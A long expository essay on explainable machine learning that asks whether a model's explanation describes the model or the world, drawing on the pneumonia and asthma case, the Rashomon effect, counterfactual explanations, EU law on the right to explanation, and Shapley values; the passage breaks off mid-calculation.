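# What an explanation of a machine-learning model is for, and whether it explains the model or the world

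## What can an explanation of a model be an explanation of?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past data and that people use to predict new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will die. Many of these functions are too large for anyone to read. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have built methods for explaining them, in a field now called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. But "explaining" can mean describing why a piece of software gave a certain output, or why a patient died, which involves a body, a disease and a hospital. The same words often fit both explanations, so they are easy to confuse, as a study of pneumonia patients shows.

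*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could interpret them. A less accurate method produced plain if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

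The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia reflected a true pattern in the records, though it looked like an error because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have picked up the same pattern, and that nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. They chose logistic regression instead, an older and simpler method. It had the same flaw, but anyone could find the number it attached to asthma and change its sign.

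Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care produced those patterns too.

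The model's *features* are the 46 facts recorded about each patient in this dataset, such as age, temperature and whether the patient has asthma. The *target* is the real quantity the model has to predict, here death or survival. The *prediction* is the number the model outputs. In symbols, a patient has features x = (x₁, …, x₄₆) and a target y, and the model is a function f whose prediction f(x) should be close to the probability of death. The *data-generating process* is whatever produced the records, including the disease, the doctors' habit of sending asthmatics to intensive care, and the conventions for filling in forms. For example, the recorded heart rate is zero for 91 per cent of the patients, because zero stood for "normal" or "not measured".

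### Three questions about one patient

When the 2015 model assigns a low risk to a man with asthma and pneumonia, one can ask why the model did so, why patients like him died less often, and whether his asthma protects him.

The model works by adding up terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The score s is the sum of a constant β₀, one term for each feature, and a few terms for pairs of features (ten pairs in the pneumonia model). It corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent, close to the average in the data. Suppose that the asthma term contributes −0.3 (an invented figure) and that no pair term involves asthma. The score then falls from −2.2 to −2.5, and the predicted risk falls to 7.6 per cent. This fully explains why the model gave this man a lower risk than an otherwise identical man without asthma, and anybody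 who has the model can check it by arithmetic.

Why patients like him died less often is a question about hospitals, and examining the model cannot answer it because none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient had. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls showing the strange rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They suggested the treatment as an explanation, and added that asthmatics probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Caruana says "probably" throughout, and although the explanation is very likely true, it rests on clinical judgement.

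Asthma does not protect patients from dying, but the records can make it look as if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5 per cent with it, and that nine in ten of them get it. Then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per cent of them die. If 11 per cent of the other patients die, a model that predicts that 6.5 per cent of asthmatics and 11 per cent of everyone else will die is right about both groups. But if a hospital sends the asthmatics home because of that prediction, 20 per cent of them will die.

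Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurer, who wants to know how much money to set aside. Asthmatics will go on getting intensive care, so a low predicted risk for them is correct. The model becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide whom to admit, although f is the same in both uses.

### Explanandum, explanans and the link between them

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever is cited to explain it the *explanans*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which surveys research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) applies these terms to machine learning and adds a third, the *explanatory link*, which is the relation that makes the explanans explain the explanandum.

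The sentence "his risk is low because he has asthma" can be read in two ways, and its grammar doesn't show which is meant. If "risk" means the number on the screen, the sentence explains a prediction, "because" refers to the model's arithmetic, and the sentence is true. But "risk" may also mean the man's real chance of dying, in which case the sentence means that asthma keeps people alive.

An explanation of a model could also explain something other than a prediction or a death. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and most of the examples below come from their two models.

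| Explanandum | Example | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Why did this patient get a 93 per cent probability of readmission? | In that patient's feature values and the terms they enter (19 hospital stays in the past year, for one) |
| The model's general behaviour | How does predicted pneumonia risk change with age? | In the shape of the whole function (flat up to 50, steep from 66 to 90) |
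| An internal part | What does this unit of a neural network respond to, and does the output depend on it? | In the network's own computations |
| The target | Why do some patients die and others recover? | In patients and hospitals |

Even when it is clear what is being explained, the explanation someone needs can depend on the comparison they have in mind. Miller stresses that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A doctor who asks why the model ranked a man below the woman in the next bed may need to hear about his age, but one who asks why it ranked him below the average patient may need to hear about his asthma.

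The links differ more sharply still, and the asthma case is useful because they point in opposite directions there.

- *Association.* Among the patients on record, those with asthma died less often than those without. This is a difference between two averages, and it is negative.
- *Cause inside the model.* Keep all the other features as they are and switch the asthma entry from 0 to 1. The prediction changes by f(asthma = 1, rest) − f(asthma = 0, rest), which is also negative.
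- *Cause in the world.* Compare how many of the same patients would die with asthma and without it, given the same treatment. On the doctors' view of the disease, this difference is positive.

People can test for a cause inside a model in a fraction of a second by changing an input and running the model again. Miller describes an account of causation on which a cause is something whose alteration changes the effect, and on that account "asthma lowered the prediction" is a valid causal claim. People would often prefer an experiment about the patients themselves, but nobody can switch a patient's asthma on and off, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. It is therefore unsurprising that people report results about the model as if they were results about patients.

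Association without causation can also occur within a model. Freiesleben and König discuss units in a bird classifier that become active when a picture contains wings. They report that when researchers remove such a unit, the network's performance changes little or not at all, so the unit's activity alone does not show that the network uses it to recognise birds.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

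The pneumonia researchers could find the asthma pattern because some of their models were simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants such models used wherever the stakes are high. She calls a model interpretable when its makers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the subject. Examples include short lists of rules, points systems like those doctors use, and sums of graphs like the 2015 pneumonia model. A black box is a function that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. People usually deal with a black box by explaining it after the fact, often with a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box and read in its place.

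Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes much the same distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretation. He also warns that no family of models is inherently readable, a point that advocates of simple models tend to overlook. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Rudin worries that a surrogate can match a model's predictions and still misstate how the model reaches them. Her example is the models judges consult to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, both factors are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well. Using it as an explanation would mean telling a defendant that the model predicts his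 arrest because he is black, which is false as a description of the computation. Whether the model is fair to him is a separate question, and the correlation is relevant to it. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reaches its output. Rudin would like people to call unfaithful ones summaries or trends of predictions rather than explanations.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The model may fit the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the interpretation may describe the model badly, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. They rightly ask for both to be as high as possible, but that would not have caught the asthma mistake. The 2015 model predicted deaths better than any of the four others that Caruana and colleagues list for the same data. Its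 area under the curve (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The description of the model is also exact, since anyone can read its asthma term directly. "Asthma protects" is a third kind of error, which treats a pattern in the data as a cause. Murdoch and colleagues leave causal inference to a separate discipline, which can test the patterns a model suggests.

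A readable model may make people more likely to mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to read their models causally because they are intelligible. They warn against this because adding or removing a few features and retraining will change the graphs for the remaining features. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination is easy to read but might be positive or negative for the same vaccine. The sign depends on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably vaccination looks harmful when those features are missing because frail people are more likely to get the vaccine.

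### Rudin's narrow use of "explanation" and Lipton's broad one

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of "how a model works, as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". In this narrow sense, the pneumonia model's asthma term is a complete explanation and needs no reference to the intensive care unit.

Lipton takes a broader view. He argues that an interpretation can be informative without shedding any light on a model's inner workings. A diagnostic system might show a doctor earlier cases that resemble the current one, and she may learn something useful from them even if the system computed its answer quite differently. Sometimes researchers train a model only to explore the data and don't care about its predictions. Murdoch and colleagues build this purpose into their definition of interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract knowledge about relationships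 in the data. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig compare the passages from Rudin and Lipton and distinguish a narrow from a broad construal of explainable AI. They connect this distinction to the one between understanding how a model works and understanding what it has learned.

People can learn about data by reading a model. Rudin herself worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The large gains came from reading the models, seeing what was wrong with the data, and repairing it, and her team also discovered false assumptions about how the data had come about. On a smaller scale, Caruana and colleagues learned something about record-keeping from the odd heart-rate graph in the pneumonia model. The graph showed no difference in risk between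 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they looked into it, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range.

The two uses call for different evidence. Under the narrow use, an explanation can be compared with the model, and the comparison can in principle be decisive. Under the broad use, that comparison is not enough. To learn about patients from a model, one also needs independent reasons to think that the model has captured the relevant part of the data-generating process. Lipton says that associations in a model need not reflect causes, and that the most one might hope for is hypotheses that scientists can then test by experiment. A reader who takes a method designed for the narrow use and reports its results in the broad sense has skipped the step of finding this independent support.

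### The Rashomon effect

Even without hidden treatments, the reasons for a model's prediction may differ from the reasons for the outcome in the world, because different models can predict the same target about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Breiman (2001) imagines searching 30 variables for the five that give the best regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and several regressions that use different variables may fit the data almost equally well.

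Two models illustrate the problem. Suppose a household's daily use of heating, y, depends on the outdoor temperature x₁ and on chance, so that in suitable units y = −x₁ + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. A weather station a few miles away records x₂ = x₁ + δ, where δ is independent of everything else and has variance 0.01. Model A predicts −x₁, with a mean squared error of 1, and Model B predicts −x₂, with a mean squared error of 1.01. With 400 days of test data, the gap of 0.01 is about equal to its standard error, so nobody could confidently say which model is better.

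On a cold day, the faithful explanation of a high prediction is the temperature at the house for model A and the temperature at the station for model B. Only the temperature at the house makes the household turn up the heating. Holding a lit match under the station's thermometer would lower model B's prediction but would not affect the boiler. Accuracy doesn't reliably identify the model that uses the temperature that affects the heating. If the thermometer at the house had a measurement error with variance 0.02, model A's error would rise to 1.02 and model B would be more accurate.

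The two models agree as long as the two temperatures move together, but the data never contained a situation like the one with the match. Freiesleben and König argue more generally that models which fit the same data and score similarly on a test set still disagree when they have to extrapolate. Many explanation methods feed a model altered inputs, and some of those inputs are as unlike the data as readings from a heated weather station.

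Rudin compares two real ways of predicting rearrest. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use, and its calculation involves more than 130 factors. The other is a model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. However, experts designed COMPAS, so it is not a machine-learning model in the strict sense, and because its formula is secret, nobody outside the company can be sure which factors matter most. Similar error rates also don't show how often the two would disagree about the same person. Still, anyone who tried to learn the causes of reoffending from the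 factors a model uses would get a very different list from each.

According to *Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, many real datasets, particularly tables of noisy data, allow many models of nearly equal accuracy. The *Rashomon set* is Rudin's term for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If this set is large, she argues, it probably contains a model that people can read, so there is often no need to use a black box. But people who fit models to learn how the data arose would be unable to determine which model generated the data, as Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

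Comparing many good models helps with the thermometers, where a second model would show that the station is dispensable. Comparing models would not have exposed the problem with the asthmatics. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the 2015 model all put them at lower risk, and the researchers were certain that the neural networks did the same. The models agreed because the pattern really was in the records, which contained no information about treatment.

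## What do people want explanations for, and do the purposes conflict?

What makes an explanation good depends on how someone will use it. A hospital that uses the pneumonia model for admissions needs to know about the asthma pattern, but an insurer doesn't. The table lists the most common purposes. In its last column, "the world" means everything outside the model, including the facts about the person it scores.

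| Purpose | Who usually asks | What they have to learn | Model or world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Developers | What the model relies on when it goes wrong | The model, judged by what people know of the world |
| Checking for discrimination | Regulators, auditors, journalists | Whether belonging to a group affects the output, and by what route | Both |
| Contesting a decision | The person affected, or a lawyer | Which facts about the person counted, how they counted, and whether they are correct | Both |
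| Recourse (advice on what to change in order to get a different decision) | The person affected | Which changes within reach would alter the decision | The model, and also the world if the change should do some real good |
| Helping a human decide | Doctors, judges, loan officers | When to follow a prediction and when to overrule it | Both |
| Discovery | Scientists | What produces the outcome | The world |
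| Safety assurance | Engineers, regulators | How the system will behave in conditions nobody has tested | Both |

Even finding faults in a model requires knowledge of the world outside it. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, discuss saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. On a cancer scan, such a map may highlight the name of the hospital. The map is then an accurate explanation of a faulty model, but a developer can recognise the fault only because she knows that a hospital's name doesn't cause tumours.

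Gilpin and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car was avoiding a person, and a court wants to know which rules led to the crash so it can decide who pays for the damage. An answer that satisfies one of them is of little use to the others.

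The model and the world are easiest to mix up when an explanation is meant to help a human decide. According to Gilpin and colleagues, a doctor who receives a warning of possible heart failure will want a list of the relevant factors, a comparison with other patients, and to know how the prognosis changes if some of the factors change. The doctor presumably wants to know what would happen if she treated the patient's blood pressure. Recomputing the prediction with a lower blood pressure answers that only if the model has captured the effect of treatment.

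Safety assurance is about how a system will behave in the future. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman compares what three communities hope to get from explanations. Her example of people concerned with deployment is DARPA, the American defence research agency, which wants users to know under what conditions a system will succeed and how it will behave later. Some researchers who look inside language models have similar hopes. Engineers want better control over their systems, and policymakers want to protect against bias and to give the people affected some say. Only the engineers' list, from a 2018 survey, includes discovering something new about the world.

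In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the proximate aim of an explanation, which is to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, from the ultimate aim it serves. In medical practice, the ultimate aim may be to save lives, and in law it may be to establish who is responsible. In science it is to understand the phenomenon, and understanding the model is at most a step towards that. Boge argues that the ultimate aim depends more on the setting than on the individual, and he thinks it is not enough to sort explanations by audience, with one kind for developers and another for patients. But even one setting may involve several aims, since someone refused a bank loan may want both to contest the decision and to get a loan next year.

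### Missing problem formulations

Lipton argued in 2016 that interpretability researchers had never properly defined their problem. He found papers that called their models interpretable without saying what that meant or why it mattered. The motives that papers did give included trust, fairness, finding causes and coping with changed conditions.

Lipton argues that people with any of these motives want something that the usual ways of scoring a model leave out, since those scores need only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but it is hard to turn ethics or legality into a number that a computer can maximise. Unless someone says what is missing, no experiment can show whether an explanation supplies it. Lipton concludes that better algorithms can't repair a badly formulated problem. He also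 observes that little of the published work would help anyone contest a decision.

Six years later, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) found the same vagueness in *Explaining Any ML Model?*. They criticise the reasoning that an algorithm gives a model a property such as interpretability, which then brings about a goal such as trust. Few authors define the property, and fewer show that it leads to the goal. Renftle and colleagues replace these words with questions a user might ask. In their example, Alice's spam filter has classified an email as spam. She might ask how the filter tells spam from other mail, how it works, why its classification differs from hers, or what distinguishes spam from normal email in general.

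They argue that current explanation algorithms address only one of seven such questions, namely how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. The question of what makes an email spam is about the world, and its right answer doesn't depend on any model. The question of how someone built the filter is about its training, which most explanation methods ignore.

Renftle and colleagues' count of one in seven depends partly on how they read the questions. They take "Why is this email classified as spam?" to be about how the filter was produced from its training data. Most people who ask it probably want to know which words triggered the filter, and *feature attribution* methods, which score each feature's importance, are meant to answer that. Renftle and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a simple approximation of a model is a technical product,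 and that its connection to trust or fairness is "far from clear".

Freiesleben and König consider the idea that explanations need no purpose the most important misconception in the field. They describe a typical paper that starts by saying models are black boxes and people need explanations for trust, transparency or finding bugs. It then presents formulas and attractive pictures, and reports that the new method beats others on a benchmark its inventors made up, but never shows that the pictures help anyone find a bug. Freiesleben and König argue that knowledge alone is not enough of a purpose while the field has no accepted definition of explanation, because only a practical purpose then connects its techniques to the real world. They advise researchers to throw away a technique if they can't think of a situation where it would help someone.

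Freiesleben and König deliberately name no offenders, so their essay doesn't show how common such papers are. But the Brookings article reports some evidence from practice, a 2020 study based on interviews with about 30 people at 20 organisations that use explanation methods. Most uses were internal. Engineers ran the methods as sanity checks and to spot spurious correlations, and explanations seldom reached the people the systems affected. The organisations worried about privacy and quality, but their biggest difficulty was being unclear about what the explanations were for. The sample is small, but the findings fit Lipton's complaint well.

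### Why age belongs in one answer and not in the other

Freiesleben and König illustrate the conflict between purposes with the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to a person's features that would have led to a different decision. It was proposed in 2017 for understanding a model, contesting its decisions and recourse. Freiesleben and König point out that people can't become younger, so advice on recourse should leave age out. But if a lender treats people differently because of their age, that may be a good reason to contest its decision, so a counterfactual for that purpose may well include age.

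An invented lender shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that its model computes

score = age/2 + income in thousands of euros

and that the lender grants a loan when the score is at least 50. A woman of 28 who earns €30,000 a year scores 14 + 30 = 44, and the lender turns her down. She would have reached 50 if she had been 40 years old with the same income, or if she had earned €36,000 at her present age.

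A program that looks for the smallest change needs a way to compare years with euros. It could count 15 years of age or €5,000 of income as one unit, because applicants typically differ by about that much. A 12-year change in the woman's age then has a size of 12/15 = 0.8, and a €6,000 change in her income has a size of 6/5 = 1.2. The change in age is smaller, so the program will report that she would have got the loan if she had been 40.

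The program searches for the altered applicant x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) ≥ 50. For recourse, the designer also requires that the applicant be able to get from x to x′, which in this example means keeping age fixed. The program now returns the income of €36,000. An extra condition can never reduce the smallest distance, and in this case it rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

Both answers are true of the model. The woman can act on the advice about income, but that advice alone won't tell her that being 12 years older counted as much with the lender as earning €6,000 more a year. She could take the answer about age to a lawyer, but it doesn't tell her what to do about her income. Neither answer gives her the whole formula. Freiesleben and König doubt that counterfactuals are the right tool for understanding a model, because each one reveals so little of it.

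The lender could send both counterfactuals in a longer letter, so their claim that purposes are "generally in conflict" seems a little strong for this case. But a program with one setting returns one kind of answer, and the lender, who chooses the setting, has an obvious reason to prefer advice about income. An applicant who doesn't know which purpose the program serves can't tell whether age is missing because it made no difference or because someone excluded it.

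A well-chosen counterfactual is also not enough for contesting a decision. Lipton suggests that an explanation can support a challenge only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they do. "You have three unpaid bills" is such a claim, since the applicant can produce the receipts. Checking it means looking at her payments, which are part of the world rather than the model. The record might be wrong even if the model handled the three bills exactly as intended.

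### Explanation and justification

Freiesleben and König also distinguish an *explanation* of a decision, which gives the actual reasons for it, from a *justification*, which gives good reasons for it. They credit the distinction to the philosopher Maya Krishnan. If the lender had turned the woman down only because her income was too low to repay the loan, that reason would both explain and justify the refusal. If her age also counted, a letter that mentions only her income may sound reasonable, but it explains only part of the decision.

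People gave justifications in place of explanations long before machine learning. Lipton mentions that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality. He says journalists and social scientists have shown that such words often disguise discrimination by race or gender. He fears that explanation methods tuned to satisfy an audience will reproduce this habit on a large scale.

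The reverse happened in England in 2020, when a simple algorithm set students' exam grades based partly on their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools. The students learned the actual reasons for their grades and found them bad, and there were protests in several cities. The Brookings article argues from this that explanation isn't enough to create trust. That is true, but the explanation arguably did what it should have. Freiesleben and König hold that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a system rather than push them into trusting it.

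Trust is missing from the table of purposes for this reason, although papers often cite it. Boge retells a report from a conference where the audience had to choose between two surgeons for a cancer operation. Their risk of dying was 15 per cent with the human surgeon and 2 per cent with the robot, but nobody knew how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. On those numbers, the robot would save 13 more patients in every hundred, so Boge reasons that explanations could save lives by making people accept more reliable methods.

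If the goal of an explanation is acceptance, then it succeeds when people like it, whether or not it is faithful. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 psychological finding that people are often satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no content. They warn of systems that people trust although the systems are not trustworthy. A soothing but false story that got patients to accept a life-saving robot would save as many lives as a true explanation, but it would also get them to accept a robot that killed 30 per cent of them.

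An explanation used to assign responsibility must give the actual reasons for a decision. Boge borrows an example in which an automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants, perhaps because of her race. If the recruiter sees an explanation that reveals her race was the reason and rejects her anyway, he can bear responsibility for the decision. If the software instead produces a respectable reason that played no part in the ranking, it deprives him of the information that would have made him responsible and deprives April of her complaint.

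### Can testing take the place of explanation?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, and that they can often achieve those goals in other ways, such as by measuring how well a system performs.

Several writers, including some who favour explanation, give reasons to think that people can trust a model without an explanation. Renftle and colleagues note that people can come to trust a technical system through its reputation and past performance. Lipton says that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. Boge cites the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who hold that extensive testing can justify relying on a model's outputs even if nobody can see how it arrives at them. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*,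 calls this strategy reliabilism and treats it as a rival to explainable AI in medicine. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

Testing can also go quite far in checking for discrimination. Suppose the invented lender approves 40 per cent of applicants under 35 and 60 per cent of those over 35. Anyone with the records can measure this gap without opening the model. An auditor can then submit the same application twice, once with an age of 28 and once with an age of 40, and see that only the older applicant gets the loan. This second test finds a cause inside the model and shows why the young woman's application failed, so it would be odd not to call it an explanation. The border between testing and explaining is therefore less sharp than Krishnan's argument requires.

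The pneumonia case is the best reply to her argument. The 2015 model's high test score didn't reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and the asthma pattern made the model more accurate on them. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have exposed the problem, but only through the deaths of asthmatic patients. Someone who suspected the asthma pattern could have checked the model's predictions for asthmatics, but nobody knew to check for the chest-pain pattern until they read the model.

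Krishnan could answer that the explanation alone did not expose the mistake either, since doctors had to recognise it. That is right, so an explanation is sometimes useful because it shows people where to apply what they already know.

Boge collects some related replies. Duede argues that judging a model's reliability may require knowing whether it obeys certain principles, and Scorzato argues that reliability is harder to assess when a model is less interpretable. Both treat explanation as a means of judging reliability, and deny that testing is always enough to do so. Grote likewise thinks that opacity in medicine matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

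Some faults in a model show up neither in tests nor in explanations. Lipton considers models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. People may trust the forecasts to be accurate but not to account for racial bias in the data or for the model's own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods. If officers record more crime where they patrol more, the forecasts will look accurate when police check them against their own records. A faithful explanation will correctly show that the model relies on those records, but finding the fault requires studying how the records were produced.

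Performance figures are least useful to an individual. If a credit model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, it is wrong about one in 20, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether the model was wrong about her. She can't learn from the figure which of her data to check or what to change. A scientist can't learn from a high score what produces an outcome, although the score suggests that there is something in the data to find. Krishnan's argument works well against the demand for explanation as a source of trust and in part against the demand for it in checks for discrimination, but it has little force where a person wants to contest a particular decision.

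### European law

European Union law mostly treats explanation as a way to contest decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court clarified what this requires in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

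A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither the required information about the assessment nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing this finding did not know what the firm had to do to comply, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025).

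The duty fell on the firm that computed the score, even though it was the operator that had refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note on the case, points to a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

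The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the phone case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises what a firm has to provide. The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. Telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

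The words "actually applied" require an explanation in Krishnan's sense, so a plausible justification would not be enough. A surrogate model that imitates the score using other features would seem to fall short too, although the press release doesn't discuss surrogates. The suggestion about different data is in effect a counterfactual. The stated aim is to let people understand and challenge the decision, and the court does not restrict the counterfactual to data a person can change. If age affected the score, it seems to belong in the answer. A firm that sends only recourse advice may not have met its duty, even if the advice is helpful.

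Two further provisions of the EU's AI Act of 2024 serve different people. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. If a company sold the pneumonia model to a hospital, the company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. Article 13 is therefore meant to help a human decide, and it gives a patient nothing directly.

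Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that relied on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like the GDPR, this helps people contest decisions, but the GDPR's rule on automated decisions concerns only those based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also applies when a loan officer reads a score and then makes up her own mind. An explanation of the model alone would not be enough in her case, because some of the reasons for the decision are hers.

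Neither article is much use for discovery, and the Act in any case exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The amended *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

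It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right to an explanation appears to exist already. But the right covers only high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system falls under the right until then. In the meantime, a customer whom the bank turns down because of an automated score can rely on the GDPR.

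## How does a technical choice decide whether the model or the data is explained?

Even when people know what they want to explain, a single setting in the program they use can turn a description of the model into a description of the data. This can happen with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In machine learning, it divides a prediction among features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls it a default tool for feature attribution. Many people compute it with SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

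### Dividing a prediction among features

In Lloyd Shapley's original problem, from 1953, a team of players earns a sum of money and has to share it out. Write v(S) for what a group S of the players would earn without the others. Now let the players join the team one at a time, and record how much the earnings rise when player i arrives. The rise depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value of player i is the average rise over all possible orders of arrival:

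φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In machine learning, features take the place of players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. The scores add up to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. But a model needs a complete input to produce an output, and the invented lender's formula needs both an age and an income. To get an output from the age alone, a program has to fill in various incomes and average the results. There are two main ways to choose those incomes.

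The *interventional* version draws the unknown values from the whole dataset. For an applicant whose known age is 28, it uses the incomes of applicants of every age, which breaks the link between age and income. The formula is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where x_S are the known values and X_R are the remaining features, drawn at random without regard to x_S.

The *observational* version keeps the link between age and income by using only the incomes of 28-year-olds, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Some writers call the interventional version marginal or off-manifold, and the observational version conditional or on-manifold.

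### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ does not use x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), their correlation ρ is 0.8, and the case to explain is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1.

With no feature available, v is the average of x₁, which is 0. With x₁ available, v is 1. The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is available. The interventional version then draws x₁ from all cases, so v is 0. The observational version draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ = 1. For standard normal features, the average of x₁ in those cases is ρ × 1 = 0.8, so v is 0.8.

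| Available features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Two features can arrive in two orders, and each order has a weight of ½. In each line below, the first term is for the order in which the feature arrives first. The interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

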